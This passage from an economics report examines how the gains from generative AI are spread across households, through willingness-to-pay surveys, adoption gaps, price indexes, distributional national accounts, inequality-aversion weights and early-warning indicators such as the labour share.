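A survey could avoid the problem by asking about something other than money. *The Digital Welfare of Nations* already includes a comparison with meeting friends. A survey could also ask how many hours of extra housework people would do each month to keep their AI tools. If the care worker would do ten hours and the engineer two, that would suggest the chatbot matters more to the care worker. This measure is imperfect too, since an hour may be harder to spare for someone with two jobs.

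### Who values generative AI most?

In their March 2026 survey, Brynjolfsson and colleagues also looked at which users wanted the most money to give up AI. Frequency of use mattered most, with regular users' median willingness to accept (WTA) $36.90 a month higher than that of otherwise similar infrequent users. Median WTA was also $9.40 higher for men than for women, $9.10 higher for people who used AI at work, and about $6 higher for each standard deviation increase in age.

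Income made no significant difference in this comparison, which holds constant how often people use AI and whether they use it at work. When the researchers controlled only for characteristics such as age, sex, education and ethnicity, users with higher incomes were significantly less likely to accept a given offer. It seems richer users value AI somewhat more, largely because they use it more.

The simpler comparison is better for dividing the total between rich and poor. If an accountant gains a lot because her job gives her many uses for AI, that reason doesn't make her gain any smaller. The fuller comparison helps explain her gain, but it removes part of the difference the statistician wants to measure.

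Work is a plausible reason for the gap. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports that in March 2026, 46% of workers with a bachelor's degree had used AI on the job to interpret, translate or summarize information, compared with 16% of workers with no more than a high school diploma. In *Who Benefits From AI?*, Bailey (2026) reports that among Americans who had used AI, 53% of those with incomes above $150,000 said it made them more productive, compared with 30% of those with incomes below $25,000. Bailey also cites a survey of 81,000 users of Anthropic's Claude in which the highest- and lowest-paid workers reported the largest productivity gains, but low-wage workers who choose Claude may not be typical.

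The Stanford sample is too small to give a reliable figure for the poorest users. Only 173 respondents had family incomes below $25,000, so about 25 saw each of the seven offers. If three of those 25 refused $500, one more refusal would raise the refusal rate from 12% to 16%, and the mean depends heavily on that rate. A survey meant to compare income groups would need several hundred people in each group.

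### People who don't use AI

All these valuations come from users, and people who don't use AI gain nothing from it directly. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026) cites a June 2025 Census survey in which 40.2% of adults in households with incomes under $25,000 said someone in the household had recently used AI, compared with 76.7% in households with incomes of $150,000 or more.

Part of this gap may reflect household size, since richer households tend to have more members and the survey question counts a whole household if any one member is a user. But *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence and Who Resists?*, a Phoenix Center regression analysis of the same survey, also finds that use rises strongly with income and education.

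To see how much adoption matters, suppose that 40.2% of people in the poorer group and 76.7% in the richer group use AI, and that every user gains $50 a month:

| | Poorer group | Richer group |
|---|---|---|
| Typical income | $20,000 | $200,000 |
| Share who use AI | 40.2% | 76.7% |
| Average monthly gain, including non-users | $20 | $38 |
| Average gain as a share of income | 1.2% | 0.23% |

The richer group gains almost twice as much in dollars but much less relative to income. For the gains to be equal as a share of income, users in the richer group would have to value AI more than five times as much as users in the poorer group. So the adoption gap alone probably doesn't overturn the conclusion that free services help poorer people more relative to income. But the gap does create a new inequality among the poor, because their average gain of $20 combines $50 for some people with nothing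 for the majority.

How we should interpret that zero depends on why people don't use AI. *Why don't people use chatbots?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) surveyed Americans in February and found that 51% never used a chatbot. Of these, 83% gave lack of interest as a reason, and 55% said they did not know how to use one. Someone who has considered AI and doesn't want it may have missed nothing, but a little training might benefit someone who would like help and can't get started.

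Differences between age groups show why statisticians need both adoption rates and valuations. Older users value AI more than younger users do, but only 23% of Americans aged 65 and over ever use a chatbot, compared with 66% of those under 30. The older people who do use AI are probably keener on it than others their age. Applying their average valuation to everyone aged 65 and over would therefore greatly overstate what that group gains.

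The differences between countries are also large. According to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1* (2026), 27.5% of working-age people in the Global North, roughly the world's richer countries, used AI in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 15.4% in the Global South. For the second quarter, IT之家's *微软报告* (2026), a Chinese summary of Microsoft's next report, gives 28.8% and 16.2%. The gap widened from 12.1 to 12.6 percentage points, but the northern rate stayed at about 1.8 times the southern rate.

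Microsoft cannot observe most AI use directly. It estimates use from anonymous data on its own products, then adjusts for how many people have access to devices and how many use mobile phones (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring AI Diffusion*). The estimates are therefore likely to be least certain in countries where few people own a computer.

The totals depend heavily on how a user is defined. Microsoft puts the US rate at 33.0% of working-age people, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues used 56% to reach their estimate of $172 billion. Microsoft's rate would lower that to about $100 billion. The two rates cover different periods and count use differently, so the rates for rich and poor groups should come from the same source.

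### Does everyone get the same AI?

Rich and poor people get much the same results when they search for a recipe on Google. But AI companies offer models of very different quality, and the best ones cost much more to run. Rich and poor people may therefore both have access to a chatbot without getting equally good service.

The testing company Artificial Analysis scores models on its Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* (November 2026) reports a score of 65 for Anthropic's best public model. *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36...*, from the same month, reports 44 for Meta's Muse Wonder and 36 for Muse Ember. Ember cost about a fiftieth as much per task as Wonder, so a company that serves millions of people for free has a strong reason to give them a model like Ember.

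Rich and poor people also tend to use different services. Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos surveyed about 5,000 American adults in March and April 2026 and asked which AI services they had used in the past week:

| | From households with $100,000 or more | From households under $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| All US adults | 50% | 24% |
| Claude users | 80% | 6% |
| Microsoft Copilot users | 64% | 15% |
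| ChatGPT users | 60% | 17% |
| Google Gemini users | 56% | 20% |
| Meta AI users | 37% | 32% |

These figures imply that adults in the higher income group were about six times as likely as those in the lower group to use Claude, but only about half as likely to use Meta AI. The sample included only 201 Claude users, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance.

The evidence does not show that poorer people get AI that scores 36 or 44 while richer people get AI that scores 65. The survey took place months before these models came out, and it did not ask which model people used. Many Claude users also have a free plan, which may not include the best model.

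In early 2026, only about 3% of Bank of America's customer households paid for an AI service, according to Bank of America Institute's *Not quite mAInstream* (2026). The share was highest among households with incomes above $125,000, and the median payment was $20 a month. The bank's records don't include plans that employers pay for, which are probably also more common among well-paid staff.

How much the quality gap matters depends on the task. The cheap model may be just as good for finding a recipe, and looking things up is the most common use. But it may be much worse at working out whether the care worker has grounds to appeal against a benefits decision. She can't easily check the advice, so she may not notice the difference, and then her WTA would not reflect it.

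For many tasks, the gap may only be a delay. If the cost of a given quality of answer keeps falling by 94% a year, an answer that costs 50 cents today will cost 3 cents next year, and a company could then afford to give it away. The delay matters more when people use AI against each other. If the care worker's landlord always has a better model than she does, improvements in hers may not help her win a dispute over the rent.

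The Stanford results do not separate a basic service from a premium one. A choice experiment could estimate how much the difference is worth to users. Researchers could ask people with a paid plan how much they would have to be paid to switch to the free version for a month, and ask free users how much they would pay for the better one. They should record each person's income and which model they use. They would also have to repeat the survey often, because a premium model may become free within a year.

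### When people gain less than they think

WTA measures what people believe a service is worth to them, and they can be wrong. In education, researchers can check those beliefs by testing what students have learned. Three randomized trials of AI tutors reported conflicting results in 2026.

In Sierra Leone, teachers led eight weeks of lessons with Google's Gemini tutor. Google DeepMind (June 2026) reports in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone...* that maths scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, more than students there typically gain in a year. That gain would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. Google tested its own product, but the result suggests that AI could bring large benefits to a poor country.

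The stronger students gained the most. Free tutoring could therefore reduce inequality between countries while increasing it within a classroom. If the stronger students also come from better-off families, as they do in many places, the average gain for Sierra Leone would overstate the gain for its poorest children.

Access alone achieved much less in the United States. In *One Click Away* (August 2026), Oreopoulos and Low studied 18 Tennessee middle schools that used the learning website Khan Academy. Students with access to the site made small gains whether or not they also had its AI tutor, and those who had the tutor seldom used it. Counting everyone with access to the tutor as a user would have greatly exaggerated the benefit.

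Liu and colleagues (October 2026), in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring...*, compared sections of the same course across 30 instructors at a US university. Access to an AI tutor appears to have lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move a median student down to about the 36th percentile.

Those students might still have wanted money to give up the tutor. If it saved them hours of work each week, some may have been happy to accept a lower grade, and their WTA would correctly show a gain. Others may have thought they were learning more when they were learning less, and their WTA would be too high. Researchers could distinguish these groups by asking students for their WTA during the course, showing them how the tutor had affected grades, and asking again.

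The error could differ between rich and poor students. A student who relies on the chatbot may not discover a misunderstanding until the exam, while one whose parents can pay for a human tutor may discover it earlier. A trial that recorded family income, test results and WTA for the same students would show whether free tutoring is worth as much to poorer students as they think it is.

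## Adding income and ownership to find each household's net gain

Price indexes cover what households buy and choice experiments cover what they get free, but neither captures changes in income. In the first table, the designer ended up worse off because her fees fell, and the retired couple better off because they owned a rental house. To measure these effects for a whole country, a statistician has to trace all income to the people who earn or own it, including income that never reaches anyone's bank account.

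### Sharing out the national income

Economists call a full record of this kind distributional national accounts. In *Distributional National Accounts*, Piketty, Saez and Zucman (2018) built one for the United States going back to 1913. They divide national income, which is GDP minus wear and tear on buildings and equipment, plus net income from abroad. Earlier estimates of inequality covered less than 60% of national income. Tax returns show only a third of income from capital, and they miss a growing share of pay because employers provide more of it as health insurance and pension contributions.

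Piketty and colleagues assign the missing income like this:

| Income missing from tax returns | Who receives it in the accounts |
|---|---|
| Employers' health and pension contributions | Workers, using survey data on who has these benefits |
| Rental value of owner-occupied homes | The owners |
| Profits that companies keep | Shareholders, in proportion to the value of their shares |
| Corporate income tax | Owners of capital, who would otherwise have had the money |

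A second version of the accounts subtracts all taxes and adds all benefits and public spending, including schools and police.

The treatment of company profits matters most for AI. If US companies' profits equal 5% of the value of their shares, a person with $100,000 in shares is counted as having $5,000 of income from them, even if the dividends were only $2,000. The rate is the same for all shares, so the method spreads the profits of a few very successful AI companies over everyone who owns any shares.

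The method also estimates most shareholdings from dividends and realized capital gains. Piketty and colleagues checked whether this underestimates the holdings of rich people who avoid dividends for tax reasons. Among people who died in 1976, the richest 0.1% earned dividends of 4.7% on their shares, close to the average of 5.1%, so dividends were a reasonable guide to shareholdings then. They are a less reliable guide for the founder of an AI start-up that has never paid a dividend.

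National income also excludes gains that come purely from higher asset prices. If AI raises the rent on a house, the accounts include the extra rent, but they record nothing if only the sale price rises. The formula for buyers and sellers described earlier can measure these gains.

Annual accounts would be slow to show the effects of AI, but Blanchet, Saez and Zucman (2023) developed monthly estimates that they update with each release of the national accounts. Both sets of accounts compare positions in the income distribution, not particular people. If AI pushes a designer from the middle to the bottom and an electrician takes her place, the middle may look unchanged. Finding each household's gain requires data that follow the same households over time.

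### When one price index hides a loss

According to Piketty and colleagues, the average pre-tax income of the poorer half of American adults stayed at about $16,000 between 1980 and 2014, while the average for all adults grew by 60%, to $64,500. Both figures are in 2014 dollars, adjusted with the same price index for every group. If prices had risen by 0.2 percentage points a year more for the poorer half than this index shows, their real income would have fallen by about 7% over the 34 years.

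With AI, the error could be much larger. Suppose that, of the two tenants in the group index example, L earns an extra $1,000 a year and H an extra $6,000. L's price index rises by 8% and H's falls by 4.8%, while the index for both together falls by 2.2%.

| | Growth in money income | Real growth, shared index | Real growth, own index |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | +3.3% | +5.7% | −4.3% |
| H | +5.0% | +7.4% | +10.3% |

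The shared index turns L's loss into a gain.

*Deflation of Distributional National Accounts* (2021) notes that some measures, such as the share of income going to the top tenth, need no price index. That makes income shares easy to calculate, but they miss differences in inflation between households. L's share of money income falls only from 20% to 19.7%, but it falls to 17.8% if we divide each household's income by its own price index.

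Grilli, Schreyer and Zwijnenburg (2026), in *Distributional National Accounts*, calculate a separate price index for each income fifth of households in 11 OECD countries. Prices for market goods rose about 0.03 points a year less for each successively richer fifth, so they rose about 0.12 points a year less for the top fifth than for the bottom. (The paper gives 0.15, but there are only four steps between the bottom fifth and the top.) The indexes use very broad spending categories, so they cannot separate AI services from other spending.

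Yet real consumption did not grow systematically more slowly for poorer households. Grilli and colleagues conclude that these households must have had faster pay growth, received more benefits or drawn on their savings. The last possibility is a reason to measure wealth too, because a family that maintains its spending by drawing down its savings is getting poorer.

Counting public services can also change the measured gains. In France between 2011 and 2016, real consumption of market goods was flat for the poorest fifth and grew by 0.66% a year for the richest fifth. With health care, education and other public services included, consumption grew by about 0.85% a year for both groups.

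### Wages after the pandemic

The choice of price index affects how much the US wage gap appears to have narrowed in recent years. Low wages grew unusually fast after the pandemic. Between 2019 and 2024, real wages rose by about 15% at the 10th percentile and 7% at the 90th, using one national index. In *Inflation inequality meets wage compression*, the economist Dube asked how much of this narrowing would remain if each wage group had its own index.

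Dube used Jaravel's indexes, which show prices rising by 23.8% for the poorest tenth of households over those five years and by 20.4% for the richest. But a low-paid worker doesn't always live in a poor household. She may be a student living with her parents, or her husband may earn much more than she does. Dube therefore used a Census survey to find the household incomes of workers at different wages, and averaged the indexes accordingly.

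| Narrowing of the gap between high and low wages | 2019–2024 | 2019–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| One national index | 8.4 points | 6.2 points |
| An index for each wage group | 7.1 points | 4.8 points |

Separate indexes remove 15% of the narrowing up to 2024 and 22% up to 2025. If Dube had matched the lowest-paid tenth of workers with the poorest tenth of households, only 5.5 points would have remained in 2024, and the correction would have been about twice as large as it should be. A study of AI could make the same mistake by combining one survey's wages with another survey's prices.

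The true correction may still be larger than Dube's, because Jaravel's indexes miss differences within categories, such as those between cheap and expensive coffee.

### How much do AI suppliers keep?

AI suppliers gain as well as users, and their gains should be counted for the households that own them or work for them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 2004 estimate by Nordhaus, the economist who measured the price of light, that innovators kept around 3% of the total returns from major technological advances in the second half of the twentieth century. They suggest that AI is following the same pattern, because American users gained $172 billion a year while AI companies' consumer revenue worldwide was only $14.2 billion. On those figures, suppliers would receive about 8% of the combined total.

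The $14.2 billion includes spending by organizations as well as consumers. It is a July 2025 forecast by the research company Gartner (2025) of worldwide spending on generative AI models in 2025. Gartner (2026) later put the 2025 figure at $13.0 billion and forecast $28.3 billion for 2026. Using the 2026 forecast raises the suppliers' part to 14%.

Revenue is also a poor measure of what suppliers gain, because they pay for computing and staff. A company with $10 billion in revenue and $12 billion in costs loses money, while the makers of its chips may make large profits. Nordhaus's 3% refers to innovators' profits over decades, so one year's revenue in a young industry can neither confirm nor contradict it. The $172 billion is uncertain too, since more than half of it comes from people who turned down a hypothetical $500. Users are probably gaining more than suppliers for now, but the ratio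 could be far from 12 to 1.

Business use adds large amounts to both sides. *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution* (Fan and Nguyen, 2026) uses records of how people in different countries use Claude to estimate that AI saves working time worth $2.7 trillion a year, or 3.4% of GDP. That is about 100 times Gartner's forecast for spending on models. But this figure measures what the saved hours would have cost, not what anyone gained. If an accountant saves an hour worth $40, her firm may keep the money as profit, cut its fees or raise her pay, or she may go home earlier.

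Fan and Nguyen find that the savings are unevenly spread across occupations. Their concentration index averages 0.4 to 0.5 in high-income countries. In developing countries it is close to 1, which means nearly all the value comes from a small group of professionals. The index does not show whether those professionals, their employers or their customers keep that value.

### What if AI stopped being free?

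The survey of AI users offers a rough way to see how higher prices would change the split. Suppose that every supplier added the same monthly fee on top of current prices, and that people would pay as much to keep AI as they say they would need to give it up. The fitted curve from the survey then gives:

| Added monthly fee | Users who stay | Extra revenue per year | Surplus left with users |
|---|---|---|---|
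| None | 100% | $0 | $172 billion |
| $20 | 44% | $12 billion | $157 billion |
| $50 | 35% | $24 billion | $141 billion |
| $200 | 24% | $65 billion | $83 billion |

At a fee of $50, nearly two thirds of users would leave and the typical user's gain would disappear, but those who stayed would still have most of the surplus. The revenue figures are probably too high, because people would pay less to keep AI than they would ask to be paid to give it up. A single supplier could not charge such a fee for long if its competitors stayed free.

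*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* examines a market in which a monopolist sells AI. The monopolist charges more than competing sellers would and sells less, which lowers total output. But the workers whom AI can replace lose less pay, because their wages follow its price. A higher price could therefore hurt the designer as a buyer but help her as an earner. The monopolist's profits are at first too small to compensate the workers who lose, but later they are more than enough. Taxing those profits could then leave every group of workers at least as well off as before AI.

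### The accounts of L and H

Economists have already combined the effects of prices, pay and assets in a single measure to study other shocks. *Are Inflationary Shocks Regressive?*, by Del Canto Monge, Grigsby and colleagues, examines whether the cost of what a household buys, including assets, rises by more than its income. According to SIEPR's summary, *Who is most affected by inflation?*, less-educated American households would need about 0.5% of a quarter's spending as compensation after a 10% jump in oil prices. Some college-educated households gain, by up to 0.25%, because share prices fall while they are saving for retirement. Asset prices matter more in these results than either goods prices or pay, so a measure that left them out could easily misidentify who gains.

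In the complete account for L and H, L still rents and H now owns its home without a mortgage. Statisticians treat H as its own landlord, so H's income and spending of $120,000 both include $36,000 in rent it pays itself.

| Yearly effect | L | H |
|---|---|---|
| Extra earnings | +$1,000 | +$6,000 |
| Change in the cost of the old basket | −$2,400 | +$5,760 |
| Free services | +$300 | +$1,500 |
| Higher rental value of own home | $0 | +$7,200 |
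| Net gain | −$1,100 | +$20,460 |

L loses 3.7% of its income and H gains 17%. The $7,200 in the fourth line only cancels the 20% rent increase on H's own home, which the second line counts as a cost.

L's rent also rises by 20%, from $13,500 to $16,200, and the extra $2,700 goes to the landlord. For L this is a real loss. For the country it is a transfer, and a national total has to include the landlord's gain. If the landlord is a third household, the total is $22,060:

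−$1,100 + $20,460 + $2,700 = $22,060

Adding only L and H gives $19,360, as if the $2,700 had disappeared. If the landlord is a property company, distributional national accounts would assign its profits to its shareholders.

The other price changes need the same check. L and H together pay $2,340 more for energy. If power stations charge more for the same electricity, their owners receive the extra money, but if the stations are burning more expensive fuel, part of it covers a real cost. Cheaper cognitive services save the two households $15,600. If part of that saving comes from human tutors cutting their fees, the tutors lose that amount.

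### Weighing L's loss against H's gain

The plain total counts a dollar the same whoever receives it. To give L's dollars more weight, economists use a parameter called inequality aversion, ε. If one household has twice the income of another, an extra dollar to the poorer one counts 2^ε times as much. H has four times L's income, so:

weight on L's dollar = (120,000 ÷ 30,000)^ε = 4^ε

With ε at 0, all dollars count equally. With ε at 1, equal percentage gains count equally, and L's dollar is worth four of H's. The third column below multiplies L's loss by its weight and adds H's gain:

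| ε | Weight on L's dollar | Weighted sum, fixed weights | Weighted sum, falling weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | +$19,360 | +$19,360 |
| 1 | 4 | +$16,060 | +$14,410 |
| 2 | 16 | +$2,860 | −$790 |
| 2.5 | 32 | −$14,740 | −$20,060 |

With fixed weights, the change is an improvement when ε is 1 or 2 and a deterioration when it is 2.5. The sum is zero when ε is about 2.1.

The last column accounts for each extra dollar mattering less to H as H gets richer. It values an income c at c^(1−ε) ÷ (1 − ε), or at the logarithm of c when ε is 1, and converts the result into dollars at their value to H at its starting income. This adjustment turns the sum negative when ε is 2. Fixed weights are fine for a gain of a few hundred dollars but not for one of $20,460.

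The case for setting ε to 1 is that every household's growth rate then counts equally. *Measuring National Income Growth Democratically* (2022) points out that growth in average income instead weights households by their share of income. When all their gains are counted, L and H's combined income grows by 12.9%, while the average of their growth rates is 6.7%. *A Democratic Measure of Household Income Growth* (2018) shows that a measure which counts each household's growth equally has a consistent interpretation in terms of welfare. Weale's *A democratic measure of national income growth* also bases the measure on the logarithm of real income, which corresponds to an ε of 1.

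A thought experiment can help people choose ε. If ε is 2, it would be worth taking up to $16 from H to give L $1, even if the other $15 were lost. Someone who finds that absurd should choose a lower value, and someone who finds it obviously right might choose a higher one. People's willingness to buy insurance is another clue, because insurance moves money from good years to bad ones. But people may feel differently about their own bad luck than about other people's poverty.

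Since people won't all agree on one value of ε, a statistician should publish the value at which the sum changes sign. The sum should also include the landlord, who has been left out so far. If the landlord also has an income of $30,000, the landlord's $2,700 gain gets the same weight as L's loss and is larger, so the sum with fixed weights is positive for any ε. If H is the landlord, the sum is still negative at ε = 2.5. Knowing who owns L's flat may therefore matter more than agreeing on ε.

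### Counting the same gain twice

Free services are the easiest gain to count twice. The AI assistant in the designer's drawing program is worth $15 a month to her, and a quality-adjusted price index would already include that amount. If a survey then asks how much she would have to be paid to give up all AI tools, her answer will include the assistant's value again.

The same problem arises with paid subscriptions and earnings. A user's survey answer includes the benefit she gets from her subscription, and a price index also records a benefit when the subscription gets cheaper. Similarly, somebody who earns an extra $1,000 thanks to AI will ask for more money to give AI up. A survey could avoid most of the problem by asking only about free tools that people use outside work.

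Counting both rent and house prices can also count the same gain twice, so the account must leave out any rise in the price of H's home that only reflects its higher rent. If H's price index excludes the rent that owners pay themselves, as an index of cash spending would, the account must also exclude the $7,200.

Another error is to count the whole value of a service as this year's gain. L's $300 comes from the $25 a month it would accept to give up free AI. If L already had a free assistant worth $20 a month at the start of the period, its gain from free AI is only the increase of $5 a month, or $60 a year.

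Average and marginal values are also easy to confuse. Suppose L asks a free chatbot 100 questions a month, worth $25 in all. The average value is 25 cents, but the last question is worth almost nothing, because L keeps asking until another question is hardly worth typing. If L asks 200 questions next month, the total value does not double to $50.

Price indexes, by contrast, use marginal values. The price of a loaf shows what the last loaf is worth to the buyer, not what she would lose by having no bread at all. Adding $25 for a chatbot to $25 spent on bread therefore combines the total value of one good with the marginal value of the other. The account for L and H avoids this mismatch if every line measures the change in the household's situation in money at the old prices.

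Grilli and colleagues face a similar difficulty with free public services. In principle, they should value an extra hour of schooling at what it is worth to each household, but nobody can observe that, so they use the cost of providing it. If AI makes schooling cheaper without making it worse, statisticians have to record the saving as a fall in price. Otherwise, children will seem to be getting less education.

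### What the models predict

Most published forecasts of AI and inequality come from models rather than accounts like these, and their results depend heavily on the assumptions. *AI Adoption and Inequality* (Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli, 2025) uses British data and measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs here from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 100, when one person has everything.

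| Change in the Gini coefficient | Wages | Wealth |
|---|---|---|
| AI | −1.73 | +7.18 |
| Earlier automation | +2.05 | +6.89 |

Wage inequality falls because AI replaces tasks in well-paid jobs. Around 60% of British workers at the 90th percentile of income work in occupations highly exposed to AI, compared with 15% at the 10th. Rockall and colleagues assume that AI will replace about as much work as earlier automation did, and that exposed workers will lose tasks to it. When they let AI make some exposed workers more productive instead, wage inequality falls less or may not fall at all.

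Wealth inequality rises by almost the same amount with AI as with older machines. The increase comes mainly from the assumption that the supply of capital is limited, so greater demand for capital raises the returns to people who already own a lot of it. In a version of the model where firms choose how much AI to adopt, a 15% tax on capital lowers the wealth Gini by 3.7 points but also reduces output by 26.9%. Output falls so much partly because the tax discourages firms from adopting AI.

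*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* predicts growing wage inequality instead. Wages rise faster than GDP for people who build AI and fall for people it can replace. Wages for workers in neither group, such as nurses and managers, keep pace with GDP. The model assumes that companies make AI entirely with human labour, so under competition all income goes to workers and none to owners. It also assumes that everyone buys the same consumer good, so households can't face different price changes, as L and H do.

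*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) focuses on ownership. It assumes that AI is more unequally owned than other capital, which is more unequally distributed than skills, and that inequality within each of the three stays constant. As evidence, it cites a Gini coefficient above 90 out of 100 for the ownership of US public shares. Under these assumptions, overall inequality rises almost automatically as AI's share of income grows. Suppose a small group receives 50% of the income from AI and 10% of all other income. If AI's share of total income grows from 10% to 40%, the group's share rises from 14% to 26%, even if nobody buys or sells any assets. The result would differ if poorer households acquired AI shares as the industry grew, for example through pension funds.

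## Indicators that could warn early of harmful concentration

The accounts for L and H measure gains and losses after they have happened. A government that wants to prevent losses needs earlier signs, and it needs different signs for different harms. Four are worth tracking separately:

1. Households can no longer afford necessities such as housing and energy.
2. Income and wealth gather with the owners of scarce assets.
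3. AI suppliers become able to raise prices again once customers depend on them.
4. Rich people and companies turn their wealth into political power.

High concentration need not be harmful. If H gained $20,460 and L gained $500, their incomes would be further apart but neither would be worse off, and the weighted sums in the previous section would be positive for any ε. L loses if H's extra money pushes up L's rent, as happened to the tenant with the sea view, or if H uses it to change the law at L's expense. Similarly, a company may have 90% of AI sales because it charges the least. Statisticians should therefore publish each measure of concentration next to a measure of other people's losses.

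### What makes a good warning sign

A good indicator changes before the harm occurs, is published quickly, gives few false alarms and is hard to game. Eviction counts are hard to game, but they rise only after families have lost their homes.

Because harmful episodes are rare, even a fairly accurate indicator can give more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose an episode begins every 20 years on average, and an indicator catches 80% of them but also goes off in 10% of quiet years. Over a century, it would give four correct alarms and nine or ten false ones, so fewer than a third of its alarms would be correct.

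Suppliers are likely to game an indicator once a regulator acts on it. If the regulator tracks subscription prices, a supplier can keep charging $20 a month but move subscribers to a weaker model.

### When housing and energy crowd out everything else

Three indicators could show that poorer households are being priced out:

| Indicator | Formula | Source and delay | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
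| Spending share on housing and energy | (Housing + energy) ÷ total spending | Consumer Expenditure Survey, yearly, published many months later | 31.6% for the poorest tenth in 2017 |
| Price ratio | Land price index ÷ AI price index | Federal land data, about two years; AI prices, a few months | Rises about 18-fold a year |
| Gap between group indexes | Index for the poorest ÷ index for the richest − 1 | Jaravel's US data, about a year; British official data, two months | US: 9% from 2002 to 2023. Britain: 0.4 points in the year to September 2026 |

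The spending share comes from Arvai and Mann's data, in which the richest tenth spent almost the same share, 31.5%. The figures are close because the data include the rent that owners are counted as paying themselves. A statistician looking for an early warning should use cash spending and separate tenants from owners. The survey's yearly tables by income group could also supply a more recent figure.

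The share spent on rent and energy can mislead even when it is measured correctly. L used to spend $16,500 of its $30,000 on them, or 55%. After the price changes it spends $20,100 of $31,000, or 65%. If L then moves to a cheaper, damp flat and saves $6,200 a year, the share falls to 45%, although L's home is worse. Tracking the money left after rent and energy, along with the size and condition of the home, is more informative. L had $13,500 left before the price changes. If it stays in its old home, it now has $10,900 left but needs $12,300 to buy the rest of its old basket.

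The ratio of land prices to AI prices is nearly useless as a warning. If AI prices fall by 94% in a year and land prices rise by 8%, the ratio rises 18-fold. If land prices fell by 10% instead, it would still rise 15-fold. Comparing rents with the pay of low earners would give a much more informative warning.

Savings may give an earlier sign than any of these, because a family usually runs them down before falling behind on rent. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) reports on a November speech by Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor. Barr cited a Fed survey in which 31% of respondents in 2025 lacked the cash to cover an emergency expense of $500 or more. The survey is yearly, though, and people can be short of cash for many reasons.

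### An alarm for slow changes

The gap between group indexes can do serious damage without ever looking alarming. Between 2002 and 2019, prices rose only about 0.35 percentage points a year faster for the poorest fifth of Americans than for the richest, but this added up to 6%. An alarm should therefore use the running total:

total gap = Σ (inflation for the poorest fifth − inflation for the richest fifth)

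Suppose a government issues a warning when the total passes 2 points. At 0.35 points a year, it would do so in the sixth year, when most of the 6% was still to come. If it had waited for a gap of 1 point in a single year, it might never have issued a warning.

The running total also copes better with random error. Suppose that errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 points affect each year's figure independently. The two rules then perform like this over ten years:

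| Rule | Chance of an alarm if the true gap is 0.35 points a year | Chance of an alarm if there is no true gap |
|---|---|---|
| One year's gap passes 1 point | 64% | 21% |
| Running total passes 2 points | About 85% | About 15% |

The running total catches more real gaps and gives fewer false alarms, because random errors partly cancel out while a real gap keeps growing.

Systematic errors do not cancel out. In Gindelsky and Martin's broader data, the gap averaged only 0.07 points a year and totaled 1.6 points after 23 years, too little to trigger a warning at the 2-point threshold. The government therefore has to decide which spending to count before it sets a threshold. The 2-point threshold was also chosen using the same history it is tested on, so its success there is weak evidence that it would work again.

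### What lowers the labour share

The labour share is the fraction of income or output that goes to workers as pay and benefits. *Productivity and Costs* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026) puts it at 52.7% for US businesses outside farming in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The share was 66.2% in late 1960, according to *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026), and 63.9% in early 2000, according to *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026).

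International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that employees' pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income in the same quarter. That puts 2026 on course to be the first year with a share below half since records began in 1929. This is a different measure that covers the whole economy, including government, because gross domestic income is all the income that production generates.

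Several things besides AI or weaker pay can lower the 49.6% figure:

- Wear and tear. Gross income includes the money that firms need to replace worn-out equipment. Suppose that total income is $100, of which $50 is pay and $16 covers wear and tear. If firms buy chips that become obsolete quickly and the $16 rises to $18, total income is $102 and the labour share drops to 49.0%. Workers and owners still divide the remaining $84 as before.
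- Taxes on production, such as sales taxes and tariffs. These are part of gross income but go to neither workers nor owners.
- Self-employment. When an employed designer goes freelance, her earnings no longer count as employees' pay.
- Labels. The owner of a small firm can take the same money as salary or as profit. Barr said that changes in how income is assigned to labour and capital explain part of the fall in the labour share, but that a downward trend remains after adjusting for them.
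- Profits that grow faster than pay. Crosby reports that corporate profits rose by $400.9 billion, or 9%, in the second quarter alone.

In the year to the third quarter, real hourly pay in US businesses rose by 0.7%, while output per hour rose by 2.4%, so most of the productivity gain did not show up in workers' pay. Average pay can also hide large differences, since it includes both a cleaner's wages and an AI engineer's bonus.

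The figures come out within about ten weeks of the end of the quarter, but early versions can change a lot. Mutikani (2026) reports in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* that the government raised its estimate of annualized productivity growth from 3.6% to 4.9%, and its estimate of the fall in labour costs per unit of output from 0.7% to 2.0%.

The labour share has a poor record as a warning sign for AI. Barr dates the start of its decline to 2001, and by the 2010s it was mostly between 54% and 57%. A warning set to trigger at 60% would have done so long before the first popular chatbots. A rule based on record lows is no better. CBS News' *This number helps explain why many Americans are down on the economy* reported the lowest share in almost 80 years in June, and the next two quarters brought new lows. The steeper decline over the past year deserves attention,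 but Barr lists three possible causes: technology that reduces demand for workers, industries dominated by fewer companies, and workers' weaker bargaining power. Comparing industries that use a lot of AI with similar ones that don't would help separate these causes.

### Two measures of top wealth shares

A top wealth share is the wealth of the richest group divided by all household wealth. The Federal Reserve has two sources for it, which give different figures. The November speech drew on the 2025 Survey of Consumer Finances. Barr's July speech, *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* (2026), used the Distributional Financial Accounts.

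| Share of US wealth | Survey, 2025 | Accounts, cited in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Richest 10% | Nearly 75% | 59% |
| Richest 0.1% | About 17% | 15% |
| Poorer half | About 2% | Under 3% |

The two sources differ partly because the accounts include the pensions that employers have promised their workers, while the survey leaves them out. A statistician who switched from one source to the other could easily report a large change in the richest tenth's share that never happened.

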